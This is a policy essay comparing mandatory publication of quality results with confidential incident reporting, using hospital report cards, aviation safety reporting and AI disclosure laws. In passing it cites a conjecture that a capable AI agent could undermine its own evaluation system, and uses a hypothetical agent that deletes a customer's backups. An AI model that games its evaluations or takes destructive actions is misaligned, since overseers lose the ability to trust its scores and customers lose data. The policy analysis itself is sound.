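In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explained why a disclosure law can encourage this. In their model, a company can pay for a test that reveals how dangerous its product is. Suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company earns $100 million if buyers know it is safe, $36 million if they know it is risky, and $64 million if they know nobody has tested it.

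If the law requires the company to publish any result it has, testing gives it an even chance of earning $100 million or $36 million, an average of $68 million. That is only $4 million more than it would earn without testing, so it won't pay more than $4 million for the test.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company can hide a bad result. Buyers know this and are warier of silent companies. In this example, when two-thirds of companies test, a silent one earns $49 million. A company that tests has an even chance of a good result, which earns $100 million, or a bad one, which it can hide and still earn $49 million. The average is $74.5 million, which is $25.5 million more than it would earn without testing, so it will pay up to that much to test. Voluntary disclosure therefore leads to more testing than mandatory disclosure, but companies hide the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell concluded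 that either rule can be better for society.

Their basic model leaves out an important reason to test, which is to find faults and fix them. A developer that expects to fix the faults it finds has more to gain from testing than these figures suggest. They also noted that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing. California and New York leave the choice of tests to developers, who therefore still have an incentive to avoid tests that could produce awkward results.

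### Is the measure at fault, or publication?

Advocates of publication can accept that all of this happens and still want the figures published. If surgeons refuse frail patients because the formula ignores frailty, the state can add frailty to the formula. Keeping the results secret would not help a frail patient find a good surgeon. Leivaditis and colleagues found that publishing heart surgery results may make surgeons avoid high-risk cases and hesitate to adopt new techniques, but they called for better risk adjustment and expert interpretation of the results rather than an end to publication.

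A measure can also remain useful after providers have learned to game it. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that American nursing homes brought in more staff and admitted fewer patients around their annual inspections. At the peak, each home had about 10 extra nursing hours a day. Almost all of the changes disappeared as soon as the inspectors left, so the ratings probably overstated the homes' usual quality. Yet a stay in a home with an above-median rating reduced a patient's chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, about 5% of the average risk. The researchers used the distance from where each patient lived to the nearest high-rated and low-rated facilities to avoid comparing healthier patients with sicker ones.

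The ratings still helped people choose a home, though they explained only about a tenth of the variation in the homes' effects on mortality. They predicted survival better among homes that changed their staffing less for inspections, which suggests that gaming made the ratings less informative.

AI evaluators can make gaming harder by publishing scores but keeping the test questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six developers competing on up to 13 tests, and compared each developer's scores with how well its models met users' needs. Keeping the questions secret narrowed the gap between the two on most tests but widened it on a few. A secret test can still reward the wrong abilities, and the simulated tests gave more weight to reasoning and coding than users did. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses to check against real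 markets.

Another method, proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is to have independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using information the public cannot see. An outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable enough AI agent could weaken its evaluation system faster than people can improve it. The conjecture is about agents rather than companies, but a company's published score would mislead readers if its model had learned to undermine the test.

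The advocates' reply works best against selection and data manipulation, which risk adjustment and audits can reduce. It is weaker against teaching to the test, because no set of measures covers everything that matters. It is also weaker against developers avoiding tests that might reveal failures, because auditors cannot check results that don't exist.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

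A fall in the published death rate could come from better surgery or from surgeons refusing the sickest patients, so it cannot show which side is right. To tell the difference, researchers need to follow everyone who might have had the operation. Dranove and colleagues therefore tracked all elderly heart-attack patients, because people who survive the first moments of a heart attack usually go to hospital regardless of how report cards affect surgeons. For AI, someone other than the developer would have to count harms everywhere people might use its models, including places the developer had stopped serving.

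To learn whether secrecy is safer than publication, researchers would have to compare publication with a scheme that collects the same figures but keeps them private. Without that comparison, they could learn only whether publication did more good than harm. Werner and Asch suggested releasing results only to the doctors concerned, who might then improve without feeling pressure to avoid high-risk patients. If private results improved care as much as public ones and surgeons kept accepting those patients, the sceptics of publication would have a good case.

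Researchers could also study what happens when a state improves its formula. If surgeons accept frail patients again once the formula includes frailty, the old formula was the problem. If they start refusing patients for some other reason that the new formula leaves out, Campbell's pessimism looks justified.

Comparing how much developers test and monitor their models before and after a disclosure law takes effect would show whether they had stopped looking for failures. The three states' incident forms don't collect this information, so a fall in reports could mean either that models had become safer or that developers had stopped looking.

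## The argument for reporting in confidence

People who favour confidential reporting care most about candour. They think developers and their staff will describe a failure fully only if nobody can use the description against them. They therefore want failures reported to a trusted body that publishes the lessons but withholds the names.

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a body for AI. Companies, researchers and members of the public would report voluntarily to a national hub, probably at NIST, which writes standards but doesn't enforce laws. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and the public would often see less detail than the government. One model for the proposal was a system through which American pilots have reported their own mistakes since the 1970s.

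### How pilots report mistakes

An airline crash in 1974 revealed that parts of the aviation system were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. But pilots had a reason not to confide in the FAA, because it can fine them and suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The resulting programme, which NASA runs, is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

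Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high, but no other aircraft is near. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot sends NASA an account of the event, with a strip that carries the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's staff can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions, then time-stamp it and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything that could identify the people involved and, according to NASA (2021), the names of companies. NASA promptly reports urgent hazards to the FAA and periodically publishes findings for the public.

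The stamped strip can spare the pilot a penalty. If the FAA learns of the error some other way, perhaps from air traffic control, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the error was inadvertent, the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years, and the pilot filed the report within 10 days. AOPA notes that pilots often file for this reason.

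The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or errors that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, in both cases with the names attached. The Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, so the secrecy mainly covers mistakes that did little or no damage.

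*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine industries. According to the paper, ASRS has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had shown. The number of reports is good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but we can't tell from it how many crashes the system prevented. The design also doesn't work everywhere. NASA runs a confidential scheme for American railways too, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

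### A duty to report, with protection

ASRS is voluntary, but confidential reporting can also be mandatory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send preliminary results within 30 days and normally finish the analysis within three months. Employers and governments must also run voluntary reporting systems for lesser events.

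In return, employers must not punish staff for what they report, and national databases must not record their names. Authorities must not use the reports to assign blame. They generally can't prosecute an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection doesn't cover people who commit wilful misconduct or severely disregard an obvious risk. Someone who has a duty to report and deliberately stays silent can also lose the protection.

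Each country publishes a yearly review with anonymised totals, trends and the action it has taken. The regulation's preamble says that governments should not base benchmarks for safety performance on the information they exchange. Passengers therefore can't use the system to compare airlines the way heart patients in New York can compare hospitals.

Congress gave American hospitals a voluntary version in the *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*. The Act protects what a hospital tells a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body that analyses errors for hospitals that contract with it. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug, and the hospital writes an analysis of the error for its PSO. The patient's lawyer cannot subpoena that analysis, and journalists cannot get it under freedom-of-information laws. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals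 it in a form that identifies the people or hospital involved risks a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act also forbids the hospital to sack the nurse for reporting the error in good faith.

The law doesn't protect the patient's medical record or documents that the hospital keeps separately from its work with the PSO. The lawyer can learn from the record what dose the patient received, but not why the hospital thinks the error happened. A judge can release the analysis for a criminal trial after checking in private that it contains evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

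### When it pays to report

All three schemes try to change the same calculation. Leave aside conscience and professional duty, and suppose that an organisation already knows about a failure and cares only about the cost to itself. It will report if:

**cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught concealing**

Suppose an AI developer learns that its agent has deleted a customer's backups. Reporting this would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales and legal claims. If it says nothing, an outsider has a 20% chance of finding out, which would cost the developer $40 million. The expected cost of saying nothing is therefore 20% × $40 million, or $8 million. This is less than the cost of reporting, so the developer says nothing.

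A safe harbour, a rule that shields an organisation from some penalties for what it reports promptly and candidly, could change this. If it cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the developer would report. Confidentiality also lowers the cost of reporting, because customers don't see the report, and New York's AI law already offers confidentiality. Better detection by outsiders would raise the expected cost of concealment. If customers, researchers and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery above 25%, that expected cost would exceed $10 million and the developer would report without any safe harbour. The developer would also report if being caught cost more than $50 million.

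Threats are less effective at getting near misses reported, because outsiders rarely discover them. An organisation with so little chance of being found out will report only if reporting has almost no downside or brings some benefit. Under ASRS, the benefit is protection from a fine for pilots who file. Getting near misses reported matters because most failures do no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

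### The option of not looking

The inequality leaves out the developer's earlier choice of whether to look for failures at all. Suppose monitoring its agents well enough to notice the deleted backups costs $1 million. If it doesn't monitor them and an outsider discovers the incident, it pays $15 million rather than $40 million, because it was careless but concealed nothing. The table shows the developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars, if the incident happens.

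| Conditions | Monitor and report | Monitor and conceal | Don't monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 20% chance of discovery | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Safe harbour, 20% chance of discovery | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| No safe harbour, 50% chance of discovery | 11 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Safe harbour, 50% chance of discovery | 6 | 21 | 7.5 |

Either reform alone persuades a developer that already monitors to report what it finds. But not monitoring remains the cheapest option until the law has a safe harbour and outsiders also become much better at detecting failures. The law could also require monitoring and penalise developers that don't do it, which could raise the cost of being caught without it from $15 million to $35 million. With a safe harbour and a 20% chance of discovery, not monitoring would then have an expected cost of $7 million, more than monitoring and reporting.

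The table also leaves out what the developer gains by finding and fixing a fault. With a safe harbour and a 20% chance of discovery, the developer will monitor and report if that gain is worth more than $3 million. Without the safe harbour, it will monitor only if the gain is worth more than $6 million, and it will still conceal what it finds. The best argument for confidentiality is that a company is more willing to learn about its failures when knowing about them is less dangerous. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear that incident reports will turn up in a lawsuit.

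### What hospitals noticed and reported

The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had reviewers examine the medical records of 780 Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2008, and estimated that care had harmed 27% of such patients. The reviewers then checked whether the hospitals' own incident reporting systems had picked up the harm. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that the systems captured 14% of the harmful events. Staff had not thought another 61% needed reporting, and the remaining 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported that time. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, those that caused death or permanent disability, according to HealthExec's *OIG: Only 14% of patient harm events are reported*.

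About half the states required hospitals to report certain events to them. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimated that, of all harmful events, 12% met a state's reporting requirements but hospitals reported only 1%. Hospitals' own systems had never identified most of the unreported events. The inspector general concluded that hospitals were more likely to have missed events than to have hidden them. A penalty for concealment would have done little about events that hospitals never noticed, though the finding doesn't prove that they chose not to look.

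PSOs began work only in 2008, so these figures describe hospitals before the 2005 law could have had much effect. A later study traced 266 harmful events from 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had caught another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The later study counted other kinds of surveillance as well as incident reports, so the change from 14% may not be an improvement. Hospitals were no more likely to notice severe harm than temporary harm.

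Hospitals often took no further action after recording a patient harm event. Of 48 recorded events that the inspector general could follow up, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of the 94 recorded events fell under federal or state reporting rules, and hospitals had reported 5 of them. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79.

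In a 2019 survey, HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, more than half of general hospitals worked with a PSO under the confidential programme, and 80% of those said that its feedback had helped prevent harm. Those are the hospitals' own opinions, with no comparison group to support them. Care harmed 25% of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2018, only slightly less than in 2008. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) credited PSOs with successes in particular regions and health systems, but concluded that nationally "the promise of the PSO program remains unfulfilled".

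One reason is that many hospitals don't trust the protection. State courts interpret it differently, and some hospitals fear that their reports will be used in lawsuits or lead the health department to punish them. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals sent data to the national network that was supposed to pool the lessons. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of legal discovery. Congress passed such a law, but hospitals still hesitated, because a safe harbour encourages reporting only if people trust it to protect them.

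The inspector general didn't compare protected hospitals with similar ones that had to publish their failures, so none of this shows that publication would have worked better. But confidentiality doesn't guarantee candour, and people can't report failures they don't notice, even in confidence.

### Who stays in the dark

Secrecy can also harm patients. Experts at one patient-safety group told the inspector general they worried that hospitals might report an event to a PSO purely to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general didn't establish whether this happens. Most of the PSOs it interviewed didn't accept reports from patients, who may know about harm that staff missed. Patients choosing a hospital can't see the confidential reports either, so a bad hospital can keep its reputation.

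Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, makes a similar objection about technology in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), arguing that when companies hide security breaches, only the attackers know about them. A confidential archive could even help attackers. Experts consulted about reporting attacks on AI agents for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that the reporting system could itself become a target.

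Supporters can answer most of the complaint about victims by limiting what stays secret. Aviation keeps ordinary errors confidential but investigates accidents openly. For AI, Bloomberg Government describes a proposal from the Future Society, a non-profit, to require reporting of deaths and other serious events but keep it voluntary for near misses. Near misses injure no one, so there is no victim with a claim to know what happened.

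Two separate reporting channels may be necessary. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because a company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. But reporting to agencies with power over companies can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

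Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely, already keep technical details to themselves, and make models that can do harm in many industries at once. The FAA also runs other voluntary schemes with the help of labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack. ASRS protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas under the American AI laws the company makes the report, and it worries about customers, investors and lawsuits. The closest match to the pilot is an engineer at the company, who has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. Croxton and colleagues therefore wanted employees who report to have legal protection against retaliation.

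### Where the three views part

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how to weigh a victim's claim to an explanation against a lesson that might spare the next victim. The rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

- Do published figures bring real gains in safety? Advocates of publication expect fewer deaths and injuries. Sceptics expect the figures to improve more than the care or the product does. Supporters of confidential reporting think private feedback could achieve as much.
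- How much selection and data manipulation does publication cause? Even its advocates expect some. If published results save 100 patients a year and 10 others die because surgeons refuse to operate on them, publication still saves lives overall, though the people it harms are the sickest. If the numbers are the other way round, the sceptics are right.
- Do AI developers respond as hospitals did? Their control over tests gives them more room for gaming than a surgeon has, but they could also fix a published fault much sooner than a hospital could.
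- Can rules change the balance? Advocates of publication put their faith in risk adjustment and audits, and supporters of confidentiality in safe harbours. The most pessimistic sceptics expect developers to find a way around any rule, including by not looking.

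## Whether hospital report cards made care better

Heart patients in New York became much less likely to die after the state began publishing results. The best-known figures, which Edward Hannan and co-authors reported in 1994, are for bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The risk-adjusted death rate fell 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Leivaditis and colleagues still consider this some of the most influential evidence in favor of publishing results.

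Critics accept that fewer patients died but doubt that publication was the reason. The size of the drop also depends on how the state calculated it. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of 27 studies, also lists New York's unadjusted death rate, which fell by 21% over the same years, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the 41% drop comes from adjusting for hospital records that showed patients becoming sicker. Patients may have been sicker, but hospitals also had a reason to record more illnesses once the state started adjusting for them.

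### New York compared with other places

Hannan and co-authors sorted New York's providers into three groups by their initial death rates. Rates fell from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best group, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle group and from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst. Chance would produce some of this pattern even if publication had no effect. Suppose 30 hospitals each do 500 operations a year and all have a true death rate of 3.5%. In any one year the unluckiest ten will average about 4.4%, and the next year they will probably be back near 3.5% without having changed anything. This effect, called regression to the mean, can explain why the worst group improved most, but not why deaths fell across the whole state. Luck would roughly even out in the state's figures, which cover all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without other heart surgery at its 30 cardiac hospitals in those four years,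 according to *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York State*, by Hannan, Kumar and colleagues.

A bigger difficulty is that death rates also fell in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting of outcomes. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) examined the 12 hospitals that performed heart surgery there, excluding a veterans' hospital. The crude death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994, and the risk-adjusted rate fell by 42% over the four years. New York's decline was about the same size, as surgeons everywhere were getting better at the operation.

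Heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont instead shared their results confidentially, trained in quality improvement and visited one another's hospitals to watch colleagues work. Gerald O'Connor and co-authors reported in 1996 that deaths after bypass surgery then fell by 24%. Their study had no control group either, so it shows only that deaths can fall sharply alongside a private programme as well as a public one.

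New York may still have done somewhat better than the country as a whole. A 1998 study by Eric Peterson and co-authors, summarised by Campanella and colleagues, looked at bypass patients aged 65 and over. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide, so more than half of New York's fall matched the national trend. After risk adjustment, the death rate fell by 10.3% a year in New York and 5.8% a year elsewhere. Ghali and colleagues, who also looked at Medicare patients but did not adjust for risk, thought the trends in New York, Massachusetts and the country were generally similar.

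New Jersey provides another comparison because it started its programme later. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared Medicare patients in several regions between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey was the only region to start a programme in that period and the only one where risk-adjusted mortality fell significantly. The timing suggests the programme may have helped, but this is only one state. Overall, the study found that such efforts were associated with lower mortality, but it grouped public report cards with formal regional improvement programmes, so it does not isolate the effect of publication.

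All these studies count only patients who had an operation, so a hospital's results can improve if it operates on healthier people. For example, New York published results for angioplasty (opening a blocked artery with a small balloon), while Michigan did not have to. In New York, 0.83% of angioplasty patients died in hospital, compared with 1.54% in Michigan, but the difference disappeared after researchers adjusted for the patients' other illnesses.

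Dranove and colleagues followed elderly heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, whether or not they had surgery. After the report cards appeared, these patients' average mortality rose by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, though the evidence for that rise was statistically marginal. Readmissions with heart failure rose by about half a percentage point. These findings are compatible with Peterson's result, because surgeons could have become better at operating while operating on fewer of the people who needed it.

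### Cleveland's patients died after they left

Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, published their death rates for several common conditions in the 1990s, but death rates did not clearly fall faster there than in the rest of the state. The first results showed improvement. The death rate for heart failure, for example, fell by half a percentage point every six months. Other researchers then found that hospital death rates were falling by 0.21 percentage points every six months in Cleveland and 0.18 elsewhere in Ohio, a difference that chance could easily explain.

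David Baker and co-authors found a more worrying problem when they followed Medicare patients in Cleveland after discharge. The table shows the change in each risk-adjusted death rate between 1991 and 1997, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance. The figures come from *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021), a review of 45 studies.

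| Condition | Deaths in hospital | Deaths soon after discharge | All deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | −4.1 | +3.0 | −0.6* |
| Heart failure | −3.7 | +1.7 | −1.4 |
| Bleeding in the gut | −2.7 | +1.4 | −0.3* |
| Chronic lung disease | −2.1 | +0.7* | −1.6 |
| Pneumonia | −4.8 | +2.3 | −0.5* |
| Stroke | −1.0* | +3.8 | +4.3 |

The programme published deaths in hospital, which fell for five of the six conditions. Deaths within 30 days, in hospital or elsewhere, fell clearly for only two and rose for stroke. One likely explanation is that hospitals were sending patients home or to nursing homes sooner. They may have done so to save money rather than to improve the published figures, but it would have lowered those figures either way. Judged by the published measure alone, Cleveland's pneumonia care would have seemed to improve enormously.

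### Public reports compared with private ones

Few researchers have compared publication directly with private feedback.

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared public reporting with private reporting and no reporting in Wisconsin. An existing scheme published results for 24 hospitals. Another 98 received either a private report on their own performance or no report, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The study surveyed all of them about their efforts to improve heart and maternity care. Where a report had shown poor performance, hospitals with public reports were making more of an effort, and the study concluded that publication added something to private feedback. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), found that care had also improved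 in the clinical area that the public report covered.

This is the best direct evidence that publicity matters. Its main weakness is that the 24 hospitals already belonged to a public scheme, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected how hard they tried. The 2003 survey also counted projects, which don't necessarily help patients.

In the Canadian province of Ontario, by contrast, deaths after bypass surgery fell before hospital reports became public. Hospitals there received no reports from 1991 to 1993, confidential reports from 1994 to 1998 and public reports from 1999 to 2001. Veena Guru and co-authors found that risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days fell by 29% between the first period and the second, and did not fall any further in the third. During the confidential years, deaths in hospital fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada, so the national trend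 can't account for all of the improvement. This timing counts against the view that publicity is what makes doctors improve, though hospitals may have already made the easy changes by 1999, and publication might have worked just as well if it had come first.

Two randomised trials in Canada come closest to showing whether report cards work. In both, researchers randomly chose which hospitals got their results early, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

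The private trial, *Administrative Data Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment* (Beck, Richard and colleagues, 2005), randomly assigned 76 Quebec hospitals to receive a confidential report on their heart-attack care immediately or 14 months later. Each report compared the hospital with similar hospitals, the provincial average and a target. For example, a report might show that 50% of elderly patients filled a prescription for beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart and protect it after a heart attack) within 30 days of discharge, against a target of 85%. The reports went to chief executives and the heads of coronary care units, and 82% of hospitals in the immediate group returned a postcard confirming receipt.

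The report cards made no detectable difference. Among patients admitted over the following winter, 74% in the early group filled a beta-blocker prescription, compared with 76% in the group still waiting for its reports. Deaths, readmissions and waiting times were also similar. Both groups had improved by about ten percentage points in three years, so a researcher who studied only the hospitals with reports would have wrongly credited the reports with that gain.

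### The Ontario trial

For *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations in Ontario to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005. The results showed how often each hospital gave the recommended treatment to eligible patients with heart attacks or heart failure. The team did not publish death rates. It sent its own nurses to read the patients' charts, partly to prevent hospitals from gaming the data.

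The January release led to 103 television, radio and newspaper stories, which the researchers estimated had reached more than 12 million Canadians. The September release got no press coverage and came after the period in which the researchers measured the results (April 2004 to March 2005).

The table shows percentages of patients before and after the January release. The last column gives the difference between the groups in percentage points, adjusted for hospital type and each hospital's starting level. It also gives the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

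| Measure | Results published early | Results not yet published | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended heart-attack care, 12 measures | 57.4 → 65.6 | 56.5 → 63.6 | +1.5 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Beta-blocker within 12 hours of arrival | 28.3 → 73.7 | 32.2 → 71.3 | +3.1 (−5.8 to 12.1) |
| Recommended heart-failure care, 6 measures | 54.8 → 54.6 | 51.8 → 53.6 | +0.6 (−4.5 to 5.7) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 11.7 → 9.8 | 12.2 → 12.2 | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
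| Deaths within a year of a heart attack | 19.2 → 19.4 | 20.2 → 22.5 | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) |

Publication did not significantly improve either of the trial's main outcomes, the two combined measures of care. Beta-blocker use rose by 45 points at the hospitals with published results, but it also rose by 39 points at the others, which again shows why the control group was necessary.

But fewer heart-attack patients died at the hospitals with published results. A difference of 2.5 points would mean 25 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients, which is a very large effect for a press release to have. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local changes could together have produced it. For example, ten hospitals began letting emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without first consulting a specialist.

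There are good reasons to be cautious about this result: deaths were a secondary outcome, the result only just reached statistical significance, and treatment had barely changed on the measures that were supposed to save lives. Tu and colleagues compared deaths in ten ways, for different groups of patients and lengths of time, and all ten comparisons favoured early publication. But the same patients appear in several of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. The one-year difference arose mostly because deaths rose in the control group. The finding is worth testing in another trial, but it isn't enough evidence on its own to base a policy on.

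In a survey of the Ontario hospitals, 73% of those with published results said they had started at least one project to improve heart-attack care because of the report cards, compared with 47% of the others. Yet there was almost no difference between the two groups in the care that the report card measured, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the Wisconsin survey. Hospitals chose different things to work on, so an average across 12 measures could also have hidden real progress on one or two.

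The trial probably underestimated how much report cards can improve care. Some of the hospitals still waiting for their results had seen the news coverage and started to improve too, which would have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The results were three to five years old when they were published, so hospitals could easily dismiss them as out of date. Hospitals also knew that their results would be published only once before the follow-up, whereas New York's surgeons faced new figures regularly.

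Neither Canadian trial compared public with private reports. Hospitals in Ontario's early group saw their own results three months before the public did, so any benefit could have come from the feedback alone. Comparing Ontario's result with Quebec's doesn't solve this, because the reports used different data and measured different things. To separate the effect of publicity, researchers would have to give every hospital its results and publish those of a randomly chosen half.

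### Medicare's national website

The United States tried disclosure on a much larger scale when Medicare published hospitals' results on a website called Hospital Compare. The site first showed how often hospitals gave recommended treatments and later added death rates. Rachel Werner, whose list of unintended consequences appears earlier, and a co-author studied 3,476 hospitals from 2004 to 2006. Over that period, the rate of recommended care rose by 3.3 percentage points for heart attacks, 7.6 for heart failure and 8.8 for pneumonia. The death rate for heart attacks fell by 0.6 percentage points, while the rates for heart failure and pneumonia did not change significantly.

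Andrew Ryan and co-authors used records from 2000 to 2008 to check whether deaths had already been falling. After allowing for existing trends, they found no benefit for heart attacks or pneumonia and a small one for heart failure. In their reviews, Prang and colleagues give the heart failure benefit as a relative reduction of 3%, but Campanella and colleagues give 8%. The main gain in Werner's study was in deaths from heart attacks, so Ryan's result suggests that much of it would have happened without the website.

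Two later studies of Hospital Compare were no more encouraging. Adam DeVore and co-authors found no significant effect on deaths or readmissions. Karen Joynt and co-authors found that deaths kept falling after the website added death rates to its information on treatments, but less than half as fast as before. Hospitals may have been running out of easy improvements by then, so the slowdown doesn't show that publishing death rates did harm. Still, supporters of publication would have expected the decline to speed up.

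Publication has a better record on some narrower problems. One study followed intensive care units that had all joined the same national programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins). In the first six months, infection rates fell about 17% further in states that had required publication for more than a year than in states with no requirement. In Ontario, cases of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals, fell by 27% after hospitals had to publish them. But a comparison of 137 American hospitals found no benefit from state laws on publishing infections. Publication may reduce infections more than deaths because staff know how to prevent infections and can see results within weeks.

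England published star ratings for hospitals, set targets for waiting times and penalised managers who missed them, while Wales did not. The number of English patients waiting between 9 and 12 months for planned treatment fell by 67%. This is one of the largest effects in the literature, but it reflects the ratings, targets and penalties together, and some hospitals moved patients around to meet the targets.

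### Effort by doctors, or choice by patients

Patients in New York could have gained a lot by using the report cards. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that people who chose a hospital or surgeon from the top quarter of the latest report had a risk-adjusted death rate of 1.59%, compared with 2.78% for those who chose from the bottom quarter. The difference is about 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

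Few patients seem to have used the report cards to choose better hospitals. In the 1994 New York study, the number of operations at good and bad providers hardly changed, so patients moving to better hospitals can't explain much of the fall in deaths. In Pennsylvania, doctors did not send more patients to heart surgeons with low death rates after the results came out. But New York surgeons with worse published rates did have 7–8% lower odds of being chosen. *Association Between Hospital Performance Metrics and Market Share* (2021) finds that American hospitals with better scores had modestly larger market shares for joint replacements and heart-attack care, but not for bypass surgery. Someone planning a hip replacement has weeks to compare hospitals, while someone who needs a bypass may have few within reach.

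Even showing patients hospital data directly can fail to change which hospital they choose. In a randomised trial of pregnant American women, 6.8% of those shown the caesarean rates of nearby hospitals chose a hospital with a low rate, compared with 7.0% of those not shown the rates.

Any benefit from publication probably came mostly from hospitals and doctors changing what they did. Prang and colleagues found benefits in 15 of 21 studies of providers' efforts to improve, but in only 5 of 10 studies of how patients chose doctors or doctors accepted patients. Hospitals in Wisconsin expected the public report to affect their image, and Hibbard and colleagues' surveys of consumers suggested that it did. Physician groups in Wisconsin later improved in areas such as cholesterol control and breast cancer screening under another public reporting scheme. But the groups told researchers that they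 could act on only some of the measures and had to choose which, according to the Commonwealth Fund, an American health-policy foundation that supported the study.

In a 2013 paper, the economist Jonathan Kolstad tried to separate pride from profit as motives among Pennsylvania's heart surgeons. The report cards gave surgeons new information about their own performance, some of which would not affect how many patients they attracted. A surgeon who cared only about income would have ignored that part. Kolstad estimated that surgeons responded four times as strongly to it as to the prospect of gaining or losing business.

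Kolstad's result supports both sides of the argument. If surgeons improve mainly because they want to be good at their work, publication can succeed even when patients never read a report card. But a confidential letter can also appeal to a surgeon's professional pride. Pennsylvania's figures were public, so we can't tell from the estimate how much of the response depended on surgeons knowing that colleagues and newspapers could see their results.

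### Why the reviews seem to disagree

Campanella and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion. They combined ten studies of deaths and found a relative risk of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.79 to 0.92). At that ratio, if 30 of every 1,000 patients would die without publication, about 25 or 26 would die with it. They classed 14 of the 27 studies in their review as positive, 9 as showing no effect, 3 as mixed and 1 (Dranove's) as negative.

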